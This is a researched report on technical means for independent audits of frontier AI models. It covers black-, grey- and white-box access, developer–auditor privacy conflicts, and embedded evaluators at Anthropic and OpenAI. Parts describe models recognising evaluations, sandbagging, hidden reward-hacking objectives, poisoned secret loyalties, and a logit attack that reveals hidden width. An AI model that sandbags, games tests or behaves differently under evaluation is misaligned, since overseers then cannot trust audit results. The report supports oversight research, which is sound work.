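# Technical means for independent audits of frontier AI models

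## What auditors need to see and what each side must keep secret

In an audit of a frontier AI model, an outside party tests the model and checks the developer's claims about its safety. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers keep the inner workings of these models secret for commercial and security reasons. Auditors have secrets too, and protecting one side's secrets makes it harder to protect the other's.

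Suppose a biosecurity group has written 300 unpublished questions about handling and modifying dangerous viruses, and a company plans to release a new language model next month. The group wants to find out whether the model would give a novice real help towards making a weapon. To do this, it wants to put the questions to a version of the model that does not refuse them, examine what happens inside the model as it answers, and check whether the answers were already in the training data. The company does not want the model's files to leave its servers, and it has never shown its training data to anyone outside. The group does not want the company to read the questions, because the company could train on them and a leaked copy could help someone plan an attack.

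Brundage and colleagues divide an audit into evaluation and verification. Evaluation measures the properties of a model or a company, for example by running the 300 questions. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as the company's claim that it removed virology papers from the training data. By their definition, both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". They report that most outside assessments today use only public information and public products.

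### Four kinds of access

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. As the model processes an input, it computes many intermediate values, called activations. It then gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

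With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as logits or selected activations, or a limited form of fine-tuning (further training on examples the auditor supplies). With white-box access, the auditor can modify the model and work with its weights, activations and gradients, which measure how the output would change if each weight moved slightly. The weights can stay on the developer's servers. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results and its staff.

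*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that white-box access lets auditors attack and interpret a model more thoroughly, and that outside-the-box access, to information such as training data, helps them aim their tests. The two kinds of access are separate, so an auditor may have the weights and still know nothing about the training data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system, and describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the auditor queries the same model the public gets and the model behaves the same way under test as it does elsewhere. The paper also explains that, apart from the cost, developers resist deeper access because it brings an auditor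 closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

### What researchers asked for in Singapore

In April 2025 more than a hundred people from universities, AI companies and governments met in Singapore to agree on research priorities. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), calls for "enablers for third-party audits", chiefly secure infrastructure that permits thorough testing while protecting intellectual property and preventing theft of the model. Ideally, audits would be double-blind, meaning that the auditor cannot directly access the model's parameters and the developer cannot know exactly which tests the auditor runs. The document treats such infrastructure as already possible, though the engineering remained to be done. It leaves open which depth of access suits which test.

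The second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), came out in July 2026 after another meeting in May. It keeps double-blindness as the ideal but updates the account of where things stand. It reports a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access to models and organisations allows more outside scrutiny, and that secure infrastructure can make such access workable. It also reports an "implementation gap" between the auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use, and acknowledges some trade-offs between scrutiny, security and efficiency.

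The word "consensus" needs a slight qualification, because the passage on double-blindness cites papers by Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, and Ben Bucknall, a contributor. But people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which would have to give auditors access, also contributed in their individual capacities.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the conflict into set notation. Call the developer M (for model owner) and the auditor E (for evaluator). Each has a private set P, the things it knows and wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set R, the things it may demand from the other so that the audit can go ahead. There is a privacy problem when

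P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

that is, when the developer's private set and the auditor's required set have at least one item in common. (The paper's own gloss on this formula swaps the two parties.) The same problem can arise in the other direction, when P_E ∩ R_M is not empty. If both overlaps exist at once, the problem is mutual.

"Information" here includes facts, files, knowledge of what the other side is currently doing, and assurances, such as an assurance that what the developer has handed over is accurate.

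Applied to the 300 virus questions, the sets look like this:

| Item | Who guards it, and why | Who requires it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and activations | Developer: training cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and a thief could misuse the model | Auditor: stronger tests, including automated searches for inputs that break the safeguards |
| Logits | Developer: outsiders can infer design details from them | Auditor: more precise results from fewer runs |
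| Helpful-only version (no training to refuse) | Developer: harm and bad publicity if it gets out | Auditor: refusals would hide what the model can do |
| Training data | Developer: costly to assemble, and possibly full of personal or copyrighted material | Auditor: to tell reasoning from recall |
| Exact model version | Developer: may give away design details, and vagueness leaves room to swap versions | Auditor: to know that the results apply to the model on sale |
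| The 300 questions | Auditor: training on them would spoil the test, and the content is hazardous | Developer: wants assurance that the auditor stays within agreed bounds and handles material securely |
| Scoring method | Auditor: a developer who knows it can tune the model to it | Developer: may see it while checking on the auditor |

Showing auditors a model's logits is a small concession that can matter to both sides. Say a question has four options and the model picks the right one with probability 0.7. An auditor who sees only answers has to estimate that probability by asking repeatedly, and after 100 tries the standard error is still about 4.6 percentage points. If each answer is a single token, an auditor who sees the logits can compute the 0.7 from one run. But an attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024 uses such outputs to recover a model's hidden dimension, a design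 figure that developers leave out of their technical reports.

Bucknall and colleagues consider training data one of the most contentious items. They give the example of a unicorn that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, drew in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in documents. The drawing looks less impressive once one learns that people have posted collections of TikZ animals online, which may have been in the training data. Similarly, a model that correctly answers a question about a virus may have seen the answer in training.

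The overlap involving the auditor's 300 questions is easier to resolve than the one involving the developer's secrets. The auditor needs some of those secrets, but the developer doesn't need to read the questions. It needs to know that the auditor is keeping to the agreement, and watching the auditor work is the easiest way to find out. Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs are attempts to provide that assurance another way, which would largely remove the conflict over the questions.

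### Testing through the developer's own interface

Most outside testing runs through an API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model on the developer's servers and receive its answers. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can see everything the auditor does. Auditors sometimes get extras, such as higher request limits, cheaper use or custom fine-tuning, but Bucknall and colleagues still judge this access to be largely what ordinary users get.

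Encrypting an auditor's questions in transit does not keep them secret from the developer, because an ordinary server has to decrypt them before the model can process them. The developer could then keep a copy, and the auditor has to trust it not to. Some companies offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether outside auditors get this option or whether anyone could verify that a company honours it.

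The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, have worked around this by keeping two secret test sets. They keep one fully private and run the other, "semi-private" set on commercial models through APIs, accepting that it may leak that way. OpenAI's o3 model was tested only on the semi-private set. The risk of a leak is more acceptable for puzzles than for questions about pathogens.

Bargaining power explains much of this. Audits have mostly been voluntary, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's terms can refuse the audit without consequence. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted legal duty could shift that power to auditors and leave the models poorly protected.

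Parts of the conflict look easy to settle. A developer could give each model version an arbitrary identifier that says nothing about its design, and a contract could forbid the auditor from using logits for extraction. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This would require developers to give up some control and both sides to trust the intermediary.

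### When the tested party knows the test

Bucknall and colleagues use a case from the car industry to warn about what can happen when a company knows a test in detail. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency notified Volkswagen that some of its cars contained software that could sense an emissions test. The software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, which closely tracked the official test procedure. When it detected no test, the emission controls underperformed. Bucknall and colleagues think it is a reasonable guess that Volkswagen might not have been able to write software that recognised the test so precisely if it had known the procedure in less detail. They acknowledge that there are good reasons to publish emissions tests.

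An AI developer could cheat an audit more easily than Volkswagen cheated emissions tests. Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect a test because the cars were in other people's hands. A developer usually knows when an audit is taking place and runs the model on its own machines, so it could serve the auditor a different version. Secret questions guard against a model tuned to the test, but they would not prevent this swap. The auditor also needs proof of which version is answering.

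A developer who knows the metric can sometimes cheat without seeing the test questions. For example, if the auditor will score a filter only on the share of dangerous requests it catches, the developer could submit one that blocks every request, which would score 100 percent but be useless.

According to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, some frontier models can now recognise that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Unlike in the Volkswagen case, this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. If an auditor's questions end up in the next model's training data, that model may well recognise the test more easily.

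### The case for letting developers see the tests

Keeping audit methods secret from the developer can make an audit less effective. ARC, the evaluation group now called METR, carried out an early audit for Anthropic, whose staff knew the model better than any outsider did. After reading the final report, they wrote in 2023 that, with more detail about the audit approach, "we could have helped ARC be more successful in identifying concerning behavior".

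Bucknall and colleagues grant that developers often have the most relevant expertise, and that closer collaboration can make an audit more effective but less independent. They reply that the developer can give the auditor more access and tell it more about the model without seeing the tests. The auditor may then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but they think this may well be an acceptable trade-off.

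That seems right but has two weaknesses. A developer who has not seen the tests may not know which facts about the model would help. The remedy also depends on developers sharing more of the information they are least willing to give, so it reduces the auditor's privacy problem by making the developer's worse.

The public also has an interest in seeing the tests, because outsiders cannot judge the quality of an audit whose tests are secret. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vet the auditors, or that tests on security-sensitive subjects could be kept private while the rest are more open.

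### The December 2026 deadline

These arrangements will soon be used much more. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

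Unlike that accord, the new pledges include dates. The latest is the end of January 2027, by which time the companies are to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. None of the five commitments Stan lists specifies what the auditors will be able to see, or whether the companies will be able to see the auditors' tests.

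## What deeper access lets an auditor find

When Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading models were mostly black-box tests. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

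### The case against black-box audits

An auditor who gets a model to help with a dangerous virus has shown that it can, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because there are far too many possible inputs to search and the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues write that black-box tests tend to miss failures such as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger.

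Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a given behavior. If a chatbot won't answer a question about viruses, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

With white-box access, the auditor can attack the model with software that uses gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would push it towards a forbidden answer, rather than trying one prompt after another. This works less well on text than on images, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues concede that some of the most effective attacks on language models still come from people writing prompts. But several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient attacks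 on open models, which the attackers then tried on the closed ones.

Auditors can also read the model's internal activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tells conservatives and liberals what each would like to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only compare answers, but one who can read the activations can train a classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than many even-handed answers.

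The last white-box technique is fine-tuning. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but a little more training can bring those abilities back. An auditor who can fine-tune a model may therefore find abilities that prompts don't reveal.

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide where to look. If the people who rated a model's answers came from a narrow group, the auditor can test for that group's biases. If the developer shares its own test results, the auditor can work on something else instead of repeating those tests. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child sexual abuse content that others had overlooked.

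Casper and colleagues based their argument on existing research and ran no experiments. They acknowledged that methods for interpreting activations were imperfect. Later experiments support some parts of their argument much better than others.

### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

The evidence is strongest for fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, "unlearn" hazardous biology. They saved eight versions from each method and added one released by other researchers, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to restore the knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that modify the model's weights or activations.

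The original model correctly answered 70 percent of the questions on a hazardous-biology test. After the most successful unlearning method, it answered 26 percent correctly, about the same as random guessing. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28 percent, so a black-box auditor might well have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised the score to 66 percent.

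On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had no access to. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new things, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge. In these attacks, though, the models seem much more likely to have recalled the knowledge than learned it, because the attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods.

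For a closed model, a score like 66 percent probably overstates what a customer could get the model to do, since most customers can only send prompts. Che and colleagues treat the difference as a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a building to bear more weight than they expect. The score is also a more realistic estimate of what a thief could do with stolen weights. However, all 65 models descend from one small model, so the size of the margin may differ for frontier systems.

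### Models that hide their abilities

A model might also do badly on a test of an ability it has, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind contest, led by UK AISI, that tested whether auditors could detect this. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. A second team of three or four people acted as auditors and had to identify the underperforming models.

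The auditors first had 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and mislabeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

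Access to activations helped the auditors a little. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in activations, correctly flagged one model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They also wrongly flagged honest models, and the auditors had no good way to tell which flags to trust.

Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one test question with a correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

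The biosecurity group with 300 virus questions may not need that proof. It wants to know what the model can do, and a short round of training could reveal that whether or not the model was holding back. But training on other kinds of test question did not work, so the group would have to train the model on at least one question like its own. If the training runs on the developer's servers, the developer could read that question.

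These results come from one team of auditors and from tests with clear right answers. The researchers had also trained the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it may be easier to get full performance from such models than from one that came to underperform some other way.

### Hidden aims

Auditing a model for a hidden aim is harder, because the auditor may not know what behaviour to look for. In 2025 Anthropic tried this in a blind exercise, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It trained a model to pursue reward hacking (getting high scores without doing the task as intended) and asked four teams with different degrees of access to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

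Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of the auditors' skill, and the same auditors can't repeat the exercise because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour each time.

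With chat alone, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool was black-box and raised this to 58.0 percent. It gives the model many varied pieces of text without the usual chat formatting and collects the continuations.

Tools that read or altered activations did worse. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained more robustly against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. With a tool that pushes activations toward honesty, the agent succeeded in only 22.3 percent of runs. The models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead.

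This is evidence against the idea that white-box access is always better, but the investigator agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on coding tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. Its activations showed features related to competitive programming, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might do more with the same evidence. To use the best black-box tools, an auditor must also be able to send raw text or write the beginning of the model's answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

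Other experiments suggest that deeper access can help auditors work out where to look. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 to secretly favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Five fixed black-box tests never detected this unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Knowing the circumstances without the name didn't help. Even with the name, the best detection rate was 17 percent.

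Lamerton and Roger also had an AI monitor read samples of the training data, with better results. When one example in eight was poisoned (written to teach the loyalty), the monitor gave its highest alarm rating to seven of 100 samples, and five of the seven were poisoned. When only one example in 32 was poisoned, it gave that rating to three samples, one of which was poisoned.

These numbers are small, and the monitor did not give its top rating to every sample that deserved it. In the easier case, about 12 of the 100 samples would have been poisoned. But an auditor needs only one real example to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that such a monitor would not flag. They did not test white-box methods.

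*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a white-box method for auditing bias that often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box comparison found little. A different black-box test then supported the white-box result, so the bias could also be detected without access to the model's internals.

### What logits are worth

Logits can spare an auditor from asking one question many times, and they do the same for a whole test. Suppose a test has 400 questions with one-token answers, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.7. If the auditor takes one answer per question, the total score will vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score made up of right and wrong answers as

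√(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.21/400), or about 2.3 percentage points. To halve it, the auditor would need four answers to every question, or 1,600 in all. With the logits, this sampling error disappears.

Some error remains because questions differ in difficulty and a test includes only a sample of them. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and reading the model's answer probabilities removes two thirds of the variance. With 400 questions, the standard error would fall from 2.5 to about 1.4 percentage points.

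None of this applies to long agent tasks. When a model spends hours on a piece of software, its success depends on thousands of tokens and on what happens along the way, which no single probability in the logits captures. The same is true when a model reasons at length before answering. For such cases, Miller recommends running the test several times and averaging the scores, which an auditor can do with black-box access.

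### Matching access to the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but says only that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three access levels to make this more specific. It considers separately how much access to the model, information about it and time evaluators get, because a company can give them a lot of one and little of another.

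| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the model's written reasoning | Adds fine-tuning and token probabilities | Adds activations, gradients and full access to safety filters |
| Information | Includes the system prompt, topics excluded from training data and a list of safeguards | Adds a detailed description of the developer's test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
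| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Proposed match in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The 20 business days, or four working weeks, come from the Code, which describes that as long enough for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, so their access fell short of the lowest level on time alone. The auditors in the sandbagging contest had 240 person-hours, or two weeks' work for three people, and still misjudged most of the models they audited.

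Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly offer AL2 already, but AL3 was further off when they wrote in January 2026. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, and no frontier company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. The biosecurity group would need something close to AL3 to check whether the answers to its virus questions were in the training data.

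They also argue that one kind of access cannot replace another. In their view, backdoors are very hard to find with black-box access, even if the auditor has the full dataset. Judging by Lamerton and Roger's monitor, this seems too pessimistic, at least when the poisoned examples are easy to recognise.

### How far to trust the company

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale with a similar name, AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). It covers the whole company and describes how much confidence an audit can justify, including whether the company could have deceived the auditor. The cost estimates are very rough.

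| Level | Typical access and length | Can detect | Cannot detect | Cost | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box plus logits; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already in January 2026 |
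| AAL-2 | Grey-box, some training data and staff interviews; months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | White-box, training data and authority to examine anything; years | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
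| AAL-4 | Adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections; continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The two scales don't match exactly. For example, AAL-1 includes logits, but Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access and leave them out of AL1.

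AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, while an AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

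Some expectations for AAL-2 look optimistic. Its auditors are supposed to use model internals to investigate sandbagging, but internals were of little help to the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' contest.

The date for AAL-2 has passed. The "implementation gap" in the second Singapore Consensus suggests that AAL-2 audits were not yet routine in July 2026, although a company may have reached that level by then. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were uncertain from the start and depended on significant investment beginning soon after January 2026.

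## Controlled interfaces and auditors inside the company

A developer can allow white-box work while keeping the weights on its own servers by running code that the auditor sends or by bringing the auditor's staff into its offices. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to bring auditors in during autumn 2026, but running outsiders' code is still mostly a proposal for closed models.

### Sending code to the model

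Structured access is controlled use of a model through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the access that published safety research had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about their needs. They found that too little access often held research back, but that different projects needed very different kinds of access. They therefore recommended research APIs that would give each project the minimum access it needs.

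Charnock and colleagues draw on that work to argue that auditors should have control over sampling, the step in which software picks each token. They also want auditors to know whether a company ran its own tests on a specially fine-tuned version of the model, because that affects how to interpret the results.

Suppose the model gets many of the biosecurity group's 300 questions wrong, and the group suspects that it knows more than its answers show. A white-box request might then go like this:

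1. The group sends a short program. The program names layer 20 of the model, takes the activations there at the end of each question, and feeds them to a probe that looks for signs that the model knows the right answer.
2. The server checks that the program uses only permitted operations, can't copy files or contact other computers, and will return only a small result.
3. The server runs the 300 questions through the model and applies the program at layer 20.
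4. The server sends back 300 scores, deletes the activations and logs the request.

Fine-tuning could work similarly. The auditor would send training examples, and the server would train a temporary copy of the model, test it, return the scores and delete the copy.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University in Boston, runs researchers' code inside large models in much this way. But the weights of the models it hosts are already public, whereas an interface to a closed model would also have to stop users from reconstructing the weights.

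Such an interface suits auditors who know what they are looking for. It is less suited to searching for a model's hidden aim, because the auditor may want to try many tools in a day and the developer would have to permit each new kind of operation.

The developer also learns about the test, because whoever approves the program can see which layer and which signs the auditor cares about, and perhaps the questions too. An automatic checker would help only if the developer's staff couldn't look inside the server. Secure enclaves are designed to block that access.

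### How logits reveal a model's width

The attack by Carlini and colleagues recovers a model's hidden dimension by exploiting how the model calculates its logits.

Just before it scores the possible next tokens, a model has a list of h numbers, called the hidden vector. Its length h is the hidden width. The model multiplies this vector, x, by a fixed matrix W to get one logit for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

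ℓ = Wx

W has V rows and h columns. If V is 100,000 and h is 4,000, each set of logits contains 100,000 numbers, but 4,000 numbers determine all of them.

Now suppose that an auditor collects the logits from n different inputs and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix L. If X holds the corresponding hidden vectors, then

L = WX and rank(L) ≤ min(n, h)

The rank is the largest number of independent columns, meaning that none is a combination of the others. With 3,000 varied inputs, the rank will normally be 3,000. With 5,000 inputs it will be 4,000, and more inputs won't raise it. The auditor can find the hidden width without seeing W or X, because it is the value at which the rank stops growing. Rounding makes the real calculation messier, but the principle is the same.

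Knowing a model's width is not enough to run or copy it, but the same structure in the logits can reveal more about the final layer.

A limit on queries should count sets of logits rather than questions, because the group gets one set for each token of an answer. If each of the 300 virus questions has a one-token answer, the group gets 300 sets and learns only that the width is at least 300. If each answer runs to 20 tokens, the group gets 6,000 sets, which is more than enough to find a width of 4,000.

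Coarser outputs offer stronger protection. For a multiple-choice test, the auditor needs the logits for only A, B, C and D. The matrix then has four rows, so its rank can't exceed four however many questions the auditor asks. The server has to keep those four tokens fixed, because otherwise an auditor might repeat the same questions with different tokens and piece together the full set of logits. This pattern would be visible in logs, and a contract could forbid it.

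Raw activations are harder to release safely. In most language models, the activations passed between layers form a list as long as the hidden width, so an auditor could find the width by counting the entries in one list. This is a good reason for the server to return the probe's scores instead of the activations.

### Clean rooms and clean teams

Developers can also invite auditors into the company and control what they take away. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, access to only the information each person's job requires, escorts, and on-site rooms for reading documents. These clean rooms let visitors study sensitive material without keeping a copy. A managed device, usually a laptop that the developer owns and configures, can similarly protect files and software by blocking copying and recording what the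 auditor opens.

Companies planning a merger use clean teams to examine prices or contracts that the two businesses must not share, and these teams give everyone else only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, in which part of the audit team would view certain material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, they suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it, though the auditor would then have to trust the system's output.

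These measures take up the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the people who know how to set them up may be busy. But auditors working inside a company can examine things they couldn't see through any interface to a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. It gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

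### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR had started to receive this access. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which get less access and less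 freedom to publish. The group with the virus questions might well get those weaker terms.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Auditor and company | What the auditor examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data, documents and tools; interviews with staff | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
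| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, using training data, saved versions of models and monitoring records | Restrictions on talking to staff and on publishing what they say |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | First phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a few models and their unedited written reasoning | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
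| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work comes closest to white-box auditing, but Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The findings go mainly to the company's staff, so outsiders may learn little.

Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with six Apollo auditors inside OpenAI. If an OpenAI employee tells them something important, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The auditors can therefore still use an employee's tip to decide what to investigate, even if they can't publish it.

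Such tips may be hard to get. Auditors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them without the company's advance approval, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This may discourage employees from raising complaints about the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that none of the auditors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that auditors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

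*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which seems the most serious limit given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will see them, but the public will not.

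### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what deep access can produce. Some of it began before the October announcement. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR saw some non-public material for the review, but its staff did not yet have employee-like access.

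On 20 October METR published a review of another Anthropic claim, that as of July its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment (the pursuit of aims that the developer didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, but it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

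METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's statements about the speed of its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, as Brinsa describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. In its November review of that part of the report (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

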